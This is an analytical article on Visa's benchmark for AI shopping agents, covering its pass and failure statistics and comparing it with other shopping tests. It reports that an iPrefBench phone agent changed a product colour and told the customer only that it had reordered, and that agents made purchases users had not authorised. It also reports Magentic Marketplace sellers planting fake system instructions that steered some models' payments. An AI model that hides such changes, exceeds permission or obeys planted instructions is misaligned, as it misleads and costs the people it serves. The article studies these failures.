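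Refusing to buy is harder when the shop sells products that almost fit. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) used such near-misses in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* to make refusal harder in a test where the model picks one of three products or chooses "no purchase". Each near-miss has features the customer strongly prefers and one that rules it out. In the invented shop, all five television sets are near-misses for the $800 customer, because each fails exactly one requirement.

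Neither Visa's press release nor Roberts's article gives the number of no-purchase scenarios among the 15, or separate pass rates for them. The whitepaper and the replays may include these figures. The best models passed 82.2% of their attempts, or 37 of 45. If three scenarios had no suitable product, a model that always bought could pass at most 36 attempts, so the best models must have declined correctly at least once. If there were only one or two such scenarios, the best models could have passed 37 attempts without declining.

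### What counted as a purchase

No model paid for anything. Visa's release uses both "making a purchase" and "recommended a purchase" for the same failed runs, so "purchase" seems to mean that the model settled on a product. The difference matters a lot to shoppers, who can ignore a bad recommendation but have to return a bad order.

The wording of the task can also change what a model does. In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) ranked a shopping agent's possible actions from recommending a product, through filling a cart and checking out, to buying. Models asked only to suggest an option went no further than recommending, so the researchers told them that the user had delegated the purchase. Roberts writes that Visa "instructed" the agents to purchase the items, which suggests a similar approach, but this is a journalist's summary and may not match Visa's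 actual instructions.

Some good answers combine a correct refusal with a useful suggestion, so they don't fit neatly into either category. A helpful shop assistant might tell the $800 customer, "Nothing in your budget does everything you need, but the Tessaro T5 does, for $870." A grader that looked only for a product name could record this as an over-budget recommendation.

### What the 54% counts

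Visa reports that 54% of failed runs ended in a purchase. About 424 of the 990 runs (42.8%) failed, so about 229 runs, or roughly 23% of the total, failed and ended in a purchase. These counts are calculated from Visa's rounded percentages, so the true number of failed runs that ended in a purchase could be two or so higher or lower.

Visa gives two reasons for these failures, which number about 229: the product did not meet "the customer's identified requirements", or the model did not uncover all the requirements. Some of the simulated customers may therefore have got a suitable product, for example when a model bought the Tessaro T5 without asking about family videos.

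The word "identified" makes the split harder to interpret. If it means requirements the model had already discovered, then buying the unsuitable Lumeo after the same omission also counts as incomplete discovery, and even separate counts for Visa's two reasons wouldn't show how many purchases were of unsuitable products. Purchases in the no-purchase scenarios are easier to interpret because every product there is unsuitable.

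EconoTimes' *Visa Finds Shopping Agents Complete Purchases in About 57% of Trials* (2026) makes a similar mistake with the pass rate by treating passes as completed purchases. A correct refusal also counts as a pass, and the 57% excludes about 229 runs in which the model bought something but failed the task. If every passed run ended in a purchase, the models bought something in about 795 runs, or 80% of the total. The share is lower if any passes were refusals.

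### The failures without a purchase

The other 46% comes to about 195 runs, or roughly 20% of the total. A run could end up there in at least three ways:

- The model declines although a suitable product exists, for example by telling the $900 customer that nothing fits.
- The model is right to decline but misses a requirement, as in the earlier example of the customer with $500.
- The model never reaches a recommendation, because it keeps asking questions or searching until the run ends.

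Roberts partly confirms this, reporting that in some cases agents "simply failed to suggest something suitable at all", which could mean that they wrongly refused or that the run never reached an answer. Under Visa's passing rule, a correct refusal must fail if discovery was incomplete, but neither Roberts nor Visa's release mentions such a case.

In *EComAgentBench*, another shopping test, models that searched deeply checked more facts but more often used up their 100 steps, and Claude Opus finished only 84.6% of its tasks. Visa's scenarios may be too short for models to run out of steps often.

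A developer would want to know which of these happened, because a model that wrongly says "nothing fits" needs a different fix from one that never stops searching. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) criticises benchmarks that score only completed tasks because they can't distinguish a correct pause from a silent failure. Visa's scoring is better, since a model can pass by declining, but the 46% still combines models that chose not to buy with any that never reached a decision.

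### Do the models lean towards buying?

The 54%, which Visa presents under the heading "Buyer beware", is weak evidence that the models are too eager to complete a sale. If most of the 15 scenarios have a suitable product, most runs should end in a purchase, and even a model with no bias toward buying would often fail by choosing the wrong television. The roughly 195 failures without a purchase suggest that the models also often failed to buy when they should have.

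A better test would compare how often models bought when no product fitted with how often they declined when one did. Suppose three of the 15 scenarios had no suitable product. Models should then decline in 198 runs and buy in the other 792. Both columns of invented figures below match Visa's totals, assuming that every run ended in a decision.

| Invented outcome | Eager to buy | Reluctant to buy |
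|---|---|---|
| Nothing fits, model buys | 150 (76% of 198) | 20 (10% of 198) |
| Nothing fits, model declines but misses a requirement | 35 | 15 |
| Something fits, model buys but fails | 79 | 209 |
| Something fits, model declines | 160 (20% of 792) | 180 (23% of 792) |
| Failed runs with a purchase | 229 | 229 |
| Failed runs without a purchase | 195 | 195 |

Even the two error rates could mislead, because every requirement rules products out, and a model that misses one will count too many products as suitable. If it never asks the $800 customer about family videos, the Lumeo seems to fit. Missing any of the other requirements also leaves at least one set that seems to fit. A model with no preference for buying could therefore make many wrong purchases because it asked too few questions.

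Visa could remove this effect by comparing only the runs in which the model uncovered every requirement. If a model knows all of the $800 customer's requirements and still buys, the cause can't be a requirement it failed to uncover, though it may have misread a specification.

Other research gives some reason to expect models to buy too readily. Shimizu and colleagues asked 15 people to play customers buying clothes or booking hotels, and to mark for each case whether the agent should not buy, ask first or buy automatically. Without further guidance on a person's limits, the study's 16 models bought in 39% to 87% of the cases where that person had not allowed an automatic purchase.

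Those figures don't transfer directly to Visa's test. The models' instructions said that the user didn't want unnecessary interruptions and that stopping at a recommendation left the job unfinished. The people were also cautious, withholding permission for an automatic purchase in 37 of 63 judgements even when the product, price and return terms were all favourable. So many of the unauthorised purchases may have been of good products.

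The same experiment is evidence against a general tendency to buy. When the price was 20% above the customer's stated limit, the models bought only 0.4% of the time. Even models that always bought below the limit stopped buying above it. But when the item was a poor match for the customer's taste, the models still bought 89% of the time. Models in Visa's test may likewise decline reliably once they have found that everything is over budget, yet treat a missing video format as a minor drawback and buy the television anyway.

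Instructions also strongly affected whether the models bought. When everything was favourable, they bought in 34% of cases under the most cautious wording and 97% under the most permissive. Under cautious instructions, they often didn't buy when people would have let them. A bias measured under one set of instructions may therefore shrink or reverse under another.

For tool use in general, Liu and colleagues found a clearer imbalance. Across 17 models, average accuracy was 80.6% when the model should act and 59.1% when it should refuse or ask for clarification. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better when it should refuse or ask. The gap was wider for tasks with conflicting constraints, where accuracy was about 90% when the model should act and 41% when it should not. These tasks are perhaps the closest to a shopping request that no product can meet, although a shopping model has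 to search the shop before it finds the conflict.

Visa's two leading models are newer than those in that study, but newer models aren't always better at holding back. Later versions of Claude and Gemini had improved at it, while later GPT-5 and DeepSeek models had become better at acting but worse at holding back.

Both studies also found that models went ahead despite having seen the problem. In the tasks where the reason to stop emerged along the way, 74% of the failures to stop came after a tool had shown the model that reason. In the shopping experiment, 60% of purchases on weak evidence came from models that had marked the evidence as missing or conflicting, so asking more questions wouldn't have prevented those purchases.

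In one example from *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a phone, a customer wanted to reorder a drinks tumbler in cream. The agent noticed that cream might be out of stock and that the shop page had "Rose Quartz" selected, then ordered that colour. It told the customer it had reordered the tumbler but didn't mention the colour change, so they had no reason to cancel. But refusing every substitute would also be a mistake. Another customer in the test would accept grilled chicken strips if the orange chicken was out of stock, so leaving the chicken out would be wrong.

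## Three runs per scenario: how the 42.8% was counted

Visa recorded each run as either a pass or a failure, whether it ended in a good purchase, a bad one, a refusal or no answer. The 42.8% figure is the number of failures divided by the number of runs. Each of the 22 models attempted 15 scenarios three times, for a total of 990 runs (22 × 15 × 3). The only number of failures that rounds to 42.8% of 990 runs is 424, so the models passed the other 566.

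Visa's press release gives percentages, but the counts follow from them in the same way.

| What Visa measured | Percentage | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that failed | 42.8% | 424 of 990 |
| Runs passed by each of the best models | 82.2% | 37 of 45 |
| Runs passed by the worst model | 28.9% | 13 of 45 |
| Runs passed by the five models that uncovered the most | 70.2% | 158 of 225 |
| Runs passed by the five that uncovered the least | 44.4% | 100 of 225 |
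| Runs passed by the five most expensive models | 67.1% | 151 of 225 |
| Runs passed by the five cheapest | 50.2% | 113 of 225 |
| Model-and-scenario pairs with three passes | 34.2% | 113 of 330 |

The fit is good evidence that each model had 45 scored runs. Five models with 45 runs each have 225 between them, and fewer than a quarter of percentages with one decimal place can come from 225 runs. All four of Visa's group averages are among them, which would happen by chance roughly once in 400 times. The fit also suggests that Visa repeated or counted any runs that crashed or timed out, because dropping them would have changed the totals.

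Since every model had the same number of runs, pooling all 990 gives the same result as averaging the 22 models' scores. Each model counts equally, regardless of how many people use it. The 42.8% failure rate therefore depends on which models were tested, and would have been 41.5% without the worst one.

### Where press reports went wrong

Roberts writes that Visa's website shows "15 separate shopping expeditions" by each of the 22 agents, which is right if an expedition means a scenario. EconoTimes changed this to say that Visa tested 22 agents "15 times each", which would make only 330 runs.

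The published scores rule out a total of 15 runs per model. With 15 runs, a model could score 80% by passing 12 or 86.7% by passing 13, but not the 82.2% reported for the two leading models. The overall failure rate of 42.8% doesn't fit either, because 141 failures out of 330 runs would be 42.7% and 142 would be 43.0%.

The Taiwanese business outlet 商傳媒 (2026) made a different mistake in *Visa發布AI購物代理首測成果*. It gave the correct 57.2% pass rate but wrote in the headline that more than half of the "scenarios" had met the consumer's needs. The 57.2% is a share of runs. A model can pass a scenario once and fail it twice, so the share of scenarios it handles successfully depends on how many of the three runs it must pass.

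Every model had at least 13 passes and at least eight failures, and Visa reported no pass mark for a model as a whole. The 42.8% is therefore not the share of models that failed, which would be 41% for nine of the 22 models and 45% for ten.

Visa's headline rounds the 42.8% failure rate to "almost half", which is loose but defensible. Visa counted 424 failures in 990 runs, 71 fewer than half. It also rounds the 57.2% pass rate to "about half".

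### Passing the same scenario three times

The test had 330 model-scenario pairs, each with three runs. The model passed all three runs in 113 pairs (34.2%).

If every run had the same 57.2% chance of passing, regardless of the model, the scenario and the other runs, about 18.7% of pairs would pass all three runs (0.572 × 0.572 × 0.572). That is 62 pairs, and Visa found almost twice as many. If each model instead always passed or always failed a given scenario, the all-three rate would equal the pass rate, 57.2%. The real figure lies between the two, which shows that passes cluster in particular models and scenarios.

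Some of the clustering comes from differences between models. A model that passes 82.2% of its runs would pass all three runs of a scenario about 56% of the time if all 15 scenarios were equally hard for it, while one that passes 28.9% would do so only 2% of the time. But these differences would raise the expected all-three rate only to about 24%, even if the scores that Roberts leaves out were spread as widely as his ranking allows. Most of the remaining gap almost certainly comes from the scenarios, because models handle some of them reliably and struggle with others.

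Visa's release doesn't give pass rates by scenario, so it isn't clear whether the models all failed the same few tasks. One model might have done well on televisions and poorly on laptops, and another the reverse. Developers could use those pass rates to decide whether to work on a weakness that all the models share or one specific to their own.

Although the results clustered, Visa writes that models "often failed" when they repeated a scenario they had already passed, and its percentages allow a rough estimate of how often. The 113 perfect sets account for 339 passes. The other 227 passes fell in the remaining 217 model-scenario pairs, none of which had more than two, so at least 114 pairs must have had both passes and failures. The same counts imply that when a model passed one run of a scenario, another of its runs on that scenario failed between 20% and 38% of the time.

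AI researchers call this kind of score pass^k, read as "pass hat k". τ-bench, the customer-service test described earlier, introduced it in 2024. It is the chance that a model succeeds in all of *k* attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks. For a task with *c* passes in *n* runs, the estimate is the share of possible groups of *k* runs that contain only passes. This equals C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*.

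Suppose a model passes two of its three runs on a scenario. Only one of the three possible pairs of runs contains two passes, so the model's pass^2 for that scenario is one third.

| Passes out of three runs | pass^1 | pass^2 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| 1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Visa's 57.2% is its models' average pass^1, and the 34.2% is their average pass^3. Their average pass^2 must be between about 35% and 46%, depending on how many of the mixed pairs had two passes.

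An older and more generous measure, pass@k, counts a task as solved if at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. It makes sense for programming, where a developer can run three versions and keep the one that works. A shopper who gets three different television recommendations usually can't tell which one is right, so pass^k suits shopping better.

The all-three rate matters more to a shop that puts a model in front of thousands of customers, many of whom want nearly the same thing, than to a single shopper, who will rarely ask for the same television three times. It is also a fairly harsh measure of an almost reliable model, since one that passes a scenario 90% of the time will still fail at least one of three runs in 27% of cases. Three runs of a single scenario are too few for Visa to distinguish that model from one that passes half the time and happened to pass all three.

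Visa's release gives the share of scenarios passed in all three runs for the whole test, but not for individual models. Ranking the models by that share could change their order. A leading model with 37 passes in 45 runs had eight failures. If each failure was in a different scenario, the model passed all three runs in only seven of the 15 scenarios. If the failures were concentrated in three scenarios, it did so in 12. A model with 34 passes could have done so in anywhere from four to 11. Someone who cares mainly about consistency might therefore prefer the third-placed model to the winners.

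### How much the ranking can tell us

Roberts gives four places in the ranking, but at least one name is garbled. He credits the top scores to "the Aragon 4 version of Google's Gemini and the Wonder version of Meta's Making". "Making" must be Muse, because the article's summary line lists Gemini and Muse as the highest scorers. "Aragon 4" is harder to interpret and may also be an error. The chart on Visa's website is a better source for the exact versions.

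The counts below come from Roberts's rounded percentages. The last column is a 95% interval, roughly the range of underlying pass rates that fits the result. It uses Wilson's formula for proportions and treats all 45 runs as if they were independent.

| Place | Model | Passes out of 45 | Pass rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint first | A Gemini model | 37 | 82% | 69% to 91% |
| Joint first | A Muse model | 37 | 82% | 69% to 91% |
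| Third | A Claude model | 34 | 76% | 61% to 86% |
| Sixth | An OpenAI model | 29 | 64% | 50% to 77% |
| Last | Not named by Roberts | 13 | 29% | 18% to 43% |

The Claude model passed three fewer runs than the leaders. Two equally good models would differ by at least three passes about half the time, so the test doesn't clearly separate first place from third. A gap of eight passes, as between first and sixth, would arise by chance about 7% of the time, which is suggestive but far from conclusive. The gap between first and last is much too large to be due to chance.

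The winners' scores are also probably slightly too high. When 22 models take a test that involves some luck, those that finish on top tend to have been luckier than average. If Visa ran the same scenarios again, the two leaders would probably still do well but score slightly below 82%.

The intervals in the table are too narrow as estimates of how the models would do on other shopping tasks. We learn less from three attempts at one television scenario than from attempts at three different scenarios, because a model that misses the HDR10+ requirement once is likely to miss it again. If the three runs always had the same result, 45 runs would give only as much information as 15 runs on separate tasks, and the interval for the leaders would widen to about 57% to 94%.

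The 45 runs are worth somewhere between 15 and 45 separate tasks. Statisticians estimate the number by dividing 45 by 1 + 2*r*, where *r* is the correlation between two runs of the same scenario. Visa's all-three rate implies an *r* of about 0.1 to 0.5 across the whole test, which gives perhaps 22 to 37 separate tasks. This estimate is rough because it treats all the models alike.

Repetition is more useful for comparing two models on these scenarios. Both models faced the same 15 customers, so a very hard scenario lowers both scores without favouring either model. A careful comparison would check which model did better on each scenario. If the Claude model's three extra losses all came from one laptop scenario, they would be little evidence of how well it shops for televisions. Visa presumably has the data for this comparison, and outsiders could make it from the replays if those include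 every run.

The headline figure has the same problem. The models all faced the same 15 scenarios, and a different 15 might have been easier or harder. Treating the 990 runs as independent ignores this, so the resulting interval of about 40% to 46% looks more precise than it is. If failure rates varied between scenarios with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, an invented but plausible figure, the interval for shopping tasks of this general kind would be about 32% to 54%. Visa says it plans to add more scenarios, which would narrow the interval far more than adding models would.

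### Cost per run

The five most expensive models passed 67.1% of their runs, the next 12 passed 55.9% (302 of 540), and the five cheapest passed 50.2%. Pass rates rise with cost across the three groups, but the middle group's rate is closer to the cheapest group's.

One or two models can greatly change the average of a group of five. If both leading models were among the five most expensive, the other three passed 77 of their 135 runs, or 57.0%. That is almost exactly the average for the whole test, so in this case paying more would have helped only with the right model. Roberts describes a chart that plots each model's success rate against its cost, which readers can use to check which models were in the group. Visa also says that high-priced models "do not guarantee success".

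Cost per run also differs from the price a laboratory charges for its model. Laboratories usually charge by the amount of text a model reads and writes, so a run costs more if the model asks more questions or compares more products. Some of the expensive models may have cost more for this reason. If so, a cheap model told to ask more questions might close part of the gap, though its cost would also rise. As EconoTimes says, the figures don't establish the cause.

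For a company choosing a model, the cost of each successful run may matter more. Suppose an expensive run costs $1.00 and a cheap one 10 cents. At the two groups' pass rates, each pass would cost about $1.49 with the expensive models and 20 cents with the cheap ones. These figures leave out the cost of failures, and one returned television could easily wipe out the savings from hundreds of cheap runs.

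### The second set of figures

When Visa announced the benchmark in Taiwan on 12 November, several of the results had changed. 蘇 reported the full set, including a 43.4% failure rate, which 李鴻典 also reported that day on the news site SETN.

| Measure | American release, 5 November | Taiwanese announcement, 12 November | Change in count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that failed | 42.8% | 43.4% | 6 more |
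| Best models' pass rate | 82.2% | 82.2% | None |
| Worst model's pass rate | 28.9% | 28.9% | None |
| Pass rate, five that uncovered the most | 70.2% | 68% | 4 to 6 fewer passes |
| Pass rate, five that uncovered the least | 44.4% | 44.4% | None |
| Pass rate, five most expensive | 67.1% | 65% | 4 or 5 fewer passes |
| Pass rate, five cheapest | 50.2% | 50% | None or 1 fewer pass |
| Pairs with three passes | 34.2% | 33% | 3 to 5 fewer pairs |
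| Failed runs that ended in a purchase | 54% | 53% | Possibly none |

Rounding explains the change from 50.2% to 50%, but not the changes from 67.1% to 65% or from 34.2% to 33%. The new failure rate corresponds to 430 failures out of 990, six more than before. The other changes fit this well, so the Taiwanese figures look like a consistent second count of nearly the same results rather than a typing error, which would have changed one number instead of six.

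Neither the American release nor the Taiwanese reports mention a correction, so any explanation is an inference. Visa may have found grading mistakes after 5 November and changed six passes to failures, or it may have rerun a few attempts. Or the Taiwanese office may have translated an earlier draft, in which case the American figures are more recent despite their earlier date. 商傳媒 reported the American figures in Taiwan on 7 November, but it was summarising foreign coverage, so its report doesn't help to date the second set.

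If the only change was that six runs switched between pass and failure, at most three of them can have ended in a purchase, because otherwise the share of failures that ended in a purchase would still round to 54%. In the others, the model would have declined to buy. A model that declines can pass only when no product suits the customer, so the figures would fit a disagreement about whether some product was suitable in one of the no-purchase scenarios. This is speculative, because changes in which models belonged to each group could also have affected the figures.

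The difference of 0.6 percentage points is much smaller than the uncertainty from having only 15 scenarios, and it changes no broad conclusion. But if Visa reports a failure rate of 42% in a second round, readers will need to know which of the two earlier figures to compare it with. Until Visa explains the discrepancy, it is safest to cite 42.8% with the date of the American release.

### No human score for comparison

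Visa invites the public to attempt the benchmark but gives no human pass rate in its release, so readers can't tell from the 42.8% whether the models are worse at this task than people. Under Visa's rule, a shop assistant who recommended the perfect television without asking about family videos would also fail, so competent assistants may pass less often than most readers will probably assume.

The release doesn't show how experienced sales staff would do under the same conditions. If they passed 95% of runs, even the best models would be well behind them, but if they passed 60%, the average model would be about as good as they are and the leading ones considerably better.

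Scores from the public website alone wouldn't settle the matter. Visitors choose to take part, some will give up halfway, and anyone who has watched the replays will know what the customer is hiding. People might also get a simpler version of the task, with different product information or no limit on the conversation. Visa could collect better data by recruiting people who had never seen the scenarios and testing them with the same simulated shopper, products and scoring rule as the models.

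Measuring the human pass rate wouldn't take many people. About 100 attempts, with each person trying a scenario only once, would be enough to estimate it to within roughly ten percentage points for these 15 scenarios. Visa could recruit sales staff to compare the models with expert help, and ordinary shoppers to compare them with asking a friend.

A third comparison, with people shopping on their own, may be the most relevant to someone deciding whether to use a shopping model at all. Many people buy a television alone after an evening of reading reviews, and some overlook a format or a return period. Visa could give volunteers the customer's needs in everyday language, let them shop without help and check whether they chose a suitable product. It would have to compare only their decisions with the models', because a person shopping for themselves has nobody to question.

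## How three other shopping tests set their tasks

A shopping model's score depends heavily on the task and the scoring rule, and other researchers' choices differ considerably from Visa's. One online marketplace's test, like Visa's, hides some of the customer's requirements, but it scores only the model's final product recommendation. Microsoft built a simulated market in which AI agents buy from other AI agents. A third test evaluates the shops rather than the shopping model.

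### One right product among 3.7 million

*EComAgentBench*, from the marketplace company Shopee, first appeared in June 2026. It has 662 tasks built from real Amazon listings and reviews, mostly for electronics and related goods. Each task has about ten requirements. On average, the opening request contains six of them, a saved profile that the model can look up contains two, and the shopper reveals the last two only when asked. The model can ask up to ten questions and take up to 100 steps, and it must finish by recommending exactly one product.

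In one task, the customer wants a wireless charger. The request describes some features indirectly, such as "older one-way trapezoidal cord connector" for micro USB. The profile adds that the charger must be black and work with smartphones. The shopper holds back two other requirements, an average rating of at least 3.5 stars and USB connectivity.

A simple program plays the shopper, giving a fixed answer when a question contains certain keywords. GPT-5.4 asked about four things, including whether the charger should use micro USB or USB-C and whether it had to be black, but got no information, apparently because it hadn't used the right words. It then asked whether the reviews had to say that the charger worked both standing up and lying down. "Reviews" was a keyword for the star rating, so the program answered that the rating had to be at least 3.5 stars.

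The shopper never mentioned USB, but GPT-5.4 passed because it recommended the charger the task's designers had in mind, which has USB. This run would probably have failed under Visa's discovery rule, though a lenient grader might have passed it, reasoning that anyone who had worked out "micro USB" already knew about the USB.

*EComAgentBench* counts a run as correct if the model recommends the target product or another product that meets every scored requirement (a "rubric" in the paper). Accuracy across seven models ranged from 19.5% to 57.1%, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest.

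Models were much less accurate on tasks with more indirect descriptions. Average accuracy was 51.8% on tasks with none or one, 36.1% on tasks with two, and 27.2% on tasks with three or more. Accuracy did not fall in this way with the total number of requirements. The models averaged 34.8% on tasks with eight or nine requirements and about 43% on tasks with more. A plainly stated requirement can help because it narrows the search. These comparisons are between different tasks, so the indirect descriptions may not account for the whole drop.

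The drop involves requirements that the customer mentions indirectly, so it is little evidence of how well models uncover what a customer withholds. But it suggests that more models would fail if Visa's simulated shopper talked about phones and children's videos instead of naming HDR10+.

### How the researchers checked the judge

An AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, decided whether each recommended product satisfied the rubrics. Most passes didn't depend on it, because 1,755 of the 1,838 correct runs ended with the exact target product, which a program can confirm by comparing product codes. The judge wrongly marked a requirement as unmet in only four of those 1,755 runs.

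The other 83 passes depended on the judge, because the model had chosen a different product. The researchers rechecked the 17 of these that came from GPT-5.4, covering 161 requirements, and found no mistakes. They didn't recheck the passes from the other six models. But even if the judge were wrong about all 83, the average accuracy would fall only from 39.7% to 37.9%.

The audit is weaker on suitable alternatives to the target product, because the researchers counted false rejections only for the target itself, where they already knew the right answer. The judge may therefore have failed some models that found a suitable charger.

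In Visa's test, product codes could confirm that a model chose the right television, but not that it uncovered every requirement.

### Why asking early didn't help

The models that uncovered the most in Visa's test passed 70.2% of their runs, compared with 44.4% for those that uncovered the least. *EComAgentBench* seems to conflict with this result, since models that asked questions early in its test did no better on hidden requirements.

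GPT-5.4 asked about four questions per task, starting almost immediately. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about one question every three tasks, typically halfway through. Yet their final choices satisfied similar shares of the requirements that only the shopper could reveal, 70.9% for GPT-5.4 and 68.6% for Opus. If the roughly 15% of runs that Opus didn't finish satisfied none of these requirements, Opus met about 81% of them in the tasks it finished, compared with 71% for GPT-5.4.

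Opus could meet requirements it had never asked about because each task describes a real product. A model that identifies the charger from the opening request and the profile meets the star rating and USB requirements without knowing the customer had them. Thorough searching can therefore make up for asking few questions, though not under Visa's rule.

The two findings also rest on different measures. Visa grouped its models by how much they uncovered, while the Shopee researchers looked at when the models asked. A model can ask early but ask poor questions, as GPT-5.4 did with its first four about the charger. The keyword system isn't a major reason that questions fail, since only 3.7% of the 651 well-aimed questions the researchers checked failed to get the answer they should have. The models that asked early were also all from OpenAI, so they may have differed from the others in ways unrelated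 to asking.

*τ-Rec-Books* (Narasimhan and Narasimhan, 2026), an experiment with book recommendations, separates these effects better. It kept each customer's request the same and changed only when the customer revealed it. One customer might want young adult science fiction published no later than 2001. In the easiest version, the customer gave every requirement at the start, and four AI models succeeded 97.5% of the time on average. When the customer gave one requirement and waited for questions about the rest, the average fell to 75.6%.

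The researchers then told the models that the customer might have unstated requirements and to ask about them before recommending a book. With this instruction, every model succeeded at least 93.1% of the time on a subset of the requests. A model can pass this test without uncovering every unstated requirement, so the improvement came mainly from better choices. Visa's comparison lacks this evidence, although choosing a book from a catalogue is simpler than choosing a television.

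That experiment also had no penalty for asking questions, and one question naming every field got all the answers. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026) describes a shopping test that penalizes questions. The model is told that each question uses up some of the shopper's patience and that a refused purchase uses up twice as much. A confident model may therefore do better to show the shopper a product and see how they react than to ask another question.

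### A market where the sellers are AI agents too

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft project, simulated a market of 100 customers and 300 businesses, each with its own AI agent. One version had Mexican restaurants and another had contractors. The customers' agents searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them, received offers and paid with simulated money.

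The customer's agent had the full request from the start, so it didn't have to question the customer. One customer, for example, wanted a plate of crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The agent had to find out which restaurants offered all of this and what they charged.

The test has no pass mark. It scores each purchase in dollars:

utility = value × fit − price

The fit is 1 if the purchase includes every item and amenity the customer asked for, and 0 otherwise. The value is twice the average price of the items. Suppose the flautas cost $11 on average, so that the value is $22. The possible results would look like this:

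| Invented outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| Pays $10 at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music | $12 |
| Pays $14 at another restaurant with both | $8 |
| Pays $9 at a restaurant without live music | −$9 |
| Buys nothing | $0 |

The researchers added up these amounts for all the customers and called the total consumer welfare.

Like Visa, they gave no credit for a product that met most of the requirements. But their score also rises when the agent finds a lower price, and a bad purchase scores worse than no purchase. Scoring in dollars would distinguish buying the wrong television from wrongly buying nothing, which count the same in Visa's 42.8%. It would also count a lucky guess as a full success, since the customer gets the same meal either way.

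GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare when choosing from only the three best-matching businesses. When the researchers increased the number of search results in the restaurant market from three to 100, welfare fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 was running with minimal reasoning, so its drop may be a poor guide to how it would perform with more reasoning.

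Most agents contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this didn't lead to better choices. The researchers suspect that the extra messages cluttered the agents' working memory and made it more likely that a poor offer would arrive first.

Between 60% and 100% of the time, the agents took the first offer they received, and they seldom took the third. This does the customer no harm if the later offers are no better, but in a real market it would reward businesses for replying quickly instead of charging less.

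The researchers also let some businesses cheat in their descriptions by inventing awards or customer reviews, warning of food poisoning at rival restaurants, or inserting fake system instructions telling agents to choose them. The most aggressive version claimed an emergency in which health inspectors had closed one competitor and the FBI was investigating others. These tactics barely affected Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o and two smaller open models often sent all their payments to the business that had planted the fake instructions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was somewhat vulnerable to the emergency version.

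These 2025 results show how much a test can depend on how many products the shop sells and how honest the sellers are. A Visa scenario with five televisions and accurate specifications could be much easier than one with 100 televisions and a few dishonest descriptions, even if the customer said the same things. The results are a poor guide to how often today's models would be misled by a fake award, because the leading models in Visa's ranking are considerably newer than those tested in 2025.

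### When the shop is the problem

In most shopping tests the task stays the same and the models vary. *Get In, Decide, Prove*, published in October 2026 by researchers at the Canadian company Evolutionairy AI, keeps the agent's task fixed and varies the merchant. It asks three questions about a shop's website:

- **Get in.** Can an agent reach the offer and its terms by a route that the merchant permits?
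- **Decide.** Do the published terms settle whether the offer meets the buyer's instructions?
- **Prove.** Could anyone show afterwards what terms the agent had accepted?

The researchers first tried this on an airline, a resort, a hotel and a subscription service that ships hardware. They wrote instructions for each one, with a fixed budget and a condition about refunds or cancellation. Three of the four merchants refused to show their offer pages to programs that identified themselves as automated. An AI assistant working in a person's ordinary browser, with the person approving each step, could read the pages at all three.

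Even with access, the agent couldn't confirm in any of the four cases that the offer met the buyer's instructions, because each merchant left either the total price or the refund terms unclear. The resort gave a nightly rate but didn't explain how it handled tax, so the agent couldn't tell whether the stay was within budget. The agent could still decide, because the resort's cancellation terms were clear and didn't suit the buyer. The airline promised penalty-free cancellation within 24 hours on one page but said on another that part of the fare was non-refundable.

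The third question had the same answer everywhere. For every term the agent could settle, the only evidence was its own record of what it had seen. If a customer later disputed a charge, the merchant could deny having shown those terms. However, the assessment stopped before checkout, and a completed purchase might have produced a receipt or a signed confirmation.

The first of two larger checks that followed covered 555 merchant sites. Neither of the two self-identifying programs could read the home page at 105 of them (18.9%), and among retail sites the share was 29%. The second check covered 330 online stores, nearly all retailers. Using the simpler of the two programs and a set of rules, the researchers could work out the full price, including tax and delivery, at only 18 stores. They found that the pages of 178 stores didn't give enough information to determine the price, usually because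 of tax, and they couldn't reach a verdict on the rest.

The figure of 18 may be too low. When an AI rater reviewed 192 of the verdicts on prices and other terms, it agreed with only 62%, and most disagreements arose because the rules had missed information on the page. The four detailed assessments also relied on a single AI assistant that had helped write the scoring rules. The researchers can't tell whether the sites refused their programs because the programs identified themselves as automated, since they didn't send any that hid it. The programs also carried no cryptographic signature. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol is meant to help shops recognise legitimate agents, so repeating the check with signed visits would be a useful test of that approach.

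If the prices in Visa's scenarios leave out tax and delivery, a model could uncover every requirement, choose the right television and pass the test, even though the customer can't afford the total. In the invented example, the Tessaro T5 costs $870 and the customer can spend $900, so any sales tax above about 3.4% would take it over the limit.

A model can also have all the necessary information about the customer and still be unable to choose because the shop hasn't published a relevant product detail. Visa's test can't reveal this problem if its product information is complete. If the models were searching real shops, some of the failures in the 42.8% may be due to the shops rather than the models.

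### The four designs compared

| | Visa | *EComAgentBench* | Bansal and colleagues | *Get In, Decide, Prove* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who plays the customer | An AI program | A script with fixed answers | Nobody; the agent has a written request | Nobody; the agent has written instructions |
| What is hidden | Some of the customer's requirements | Requirements in a profile and behind questions | What each business offers and charges | Any terms the merchant hasn't published |
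| Can declining be correct? | Yes | No | It scores zero, which beats a bad purchase | Yes, if one published term rules the offer out |
| What counts as a pass | Uncovering every requirement and deciding correctly | The target product, or one that meets every requirement | No pass mark; value minus price | The merchant's pages settle every condition |
| Where the task stops | Before payment | At the recommendation | After a simulated payment | Before checkout |

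### Was Visa's benchmark the first of its kind?

Visa's footnote limits the claim to benchmarks for agentic commerce that require both full discovery and a correct decision about whether to buy. None of the other three designs in the table requires both. *EComAgentBench* comes closest, but it never lets a model decline to buy, and GPT-5.4 passed the charger task without being told about USB.

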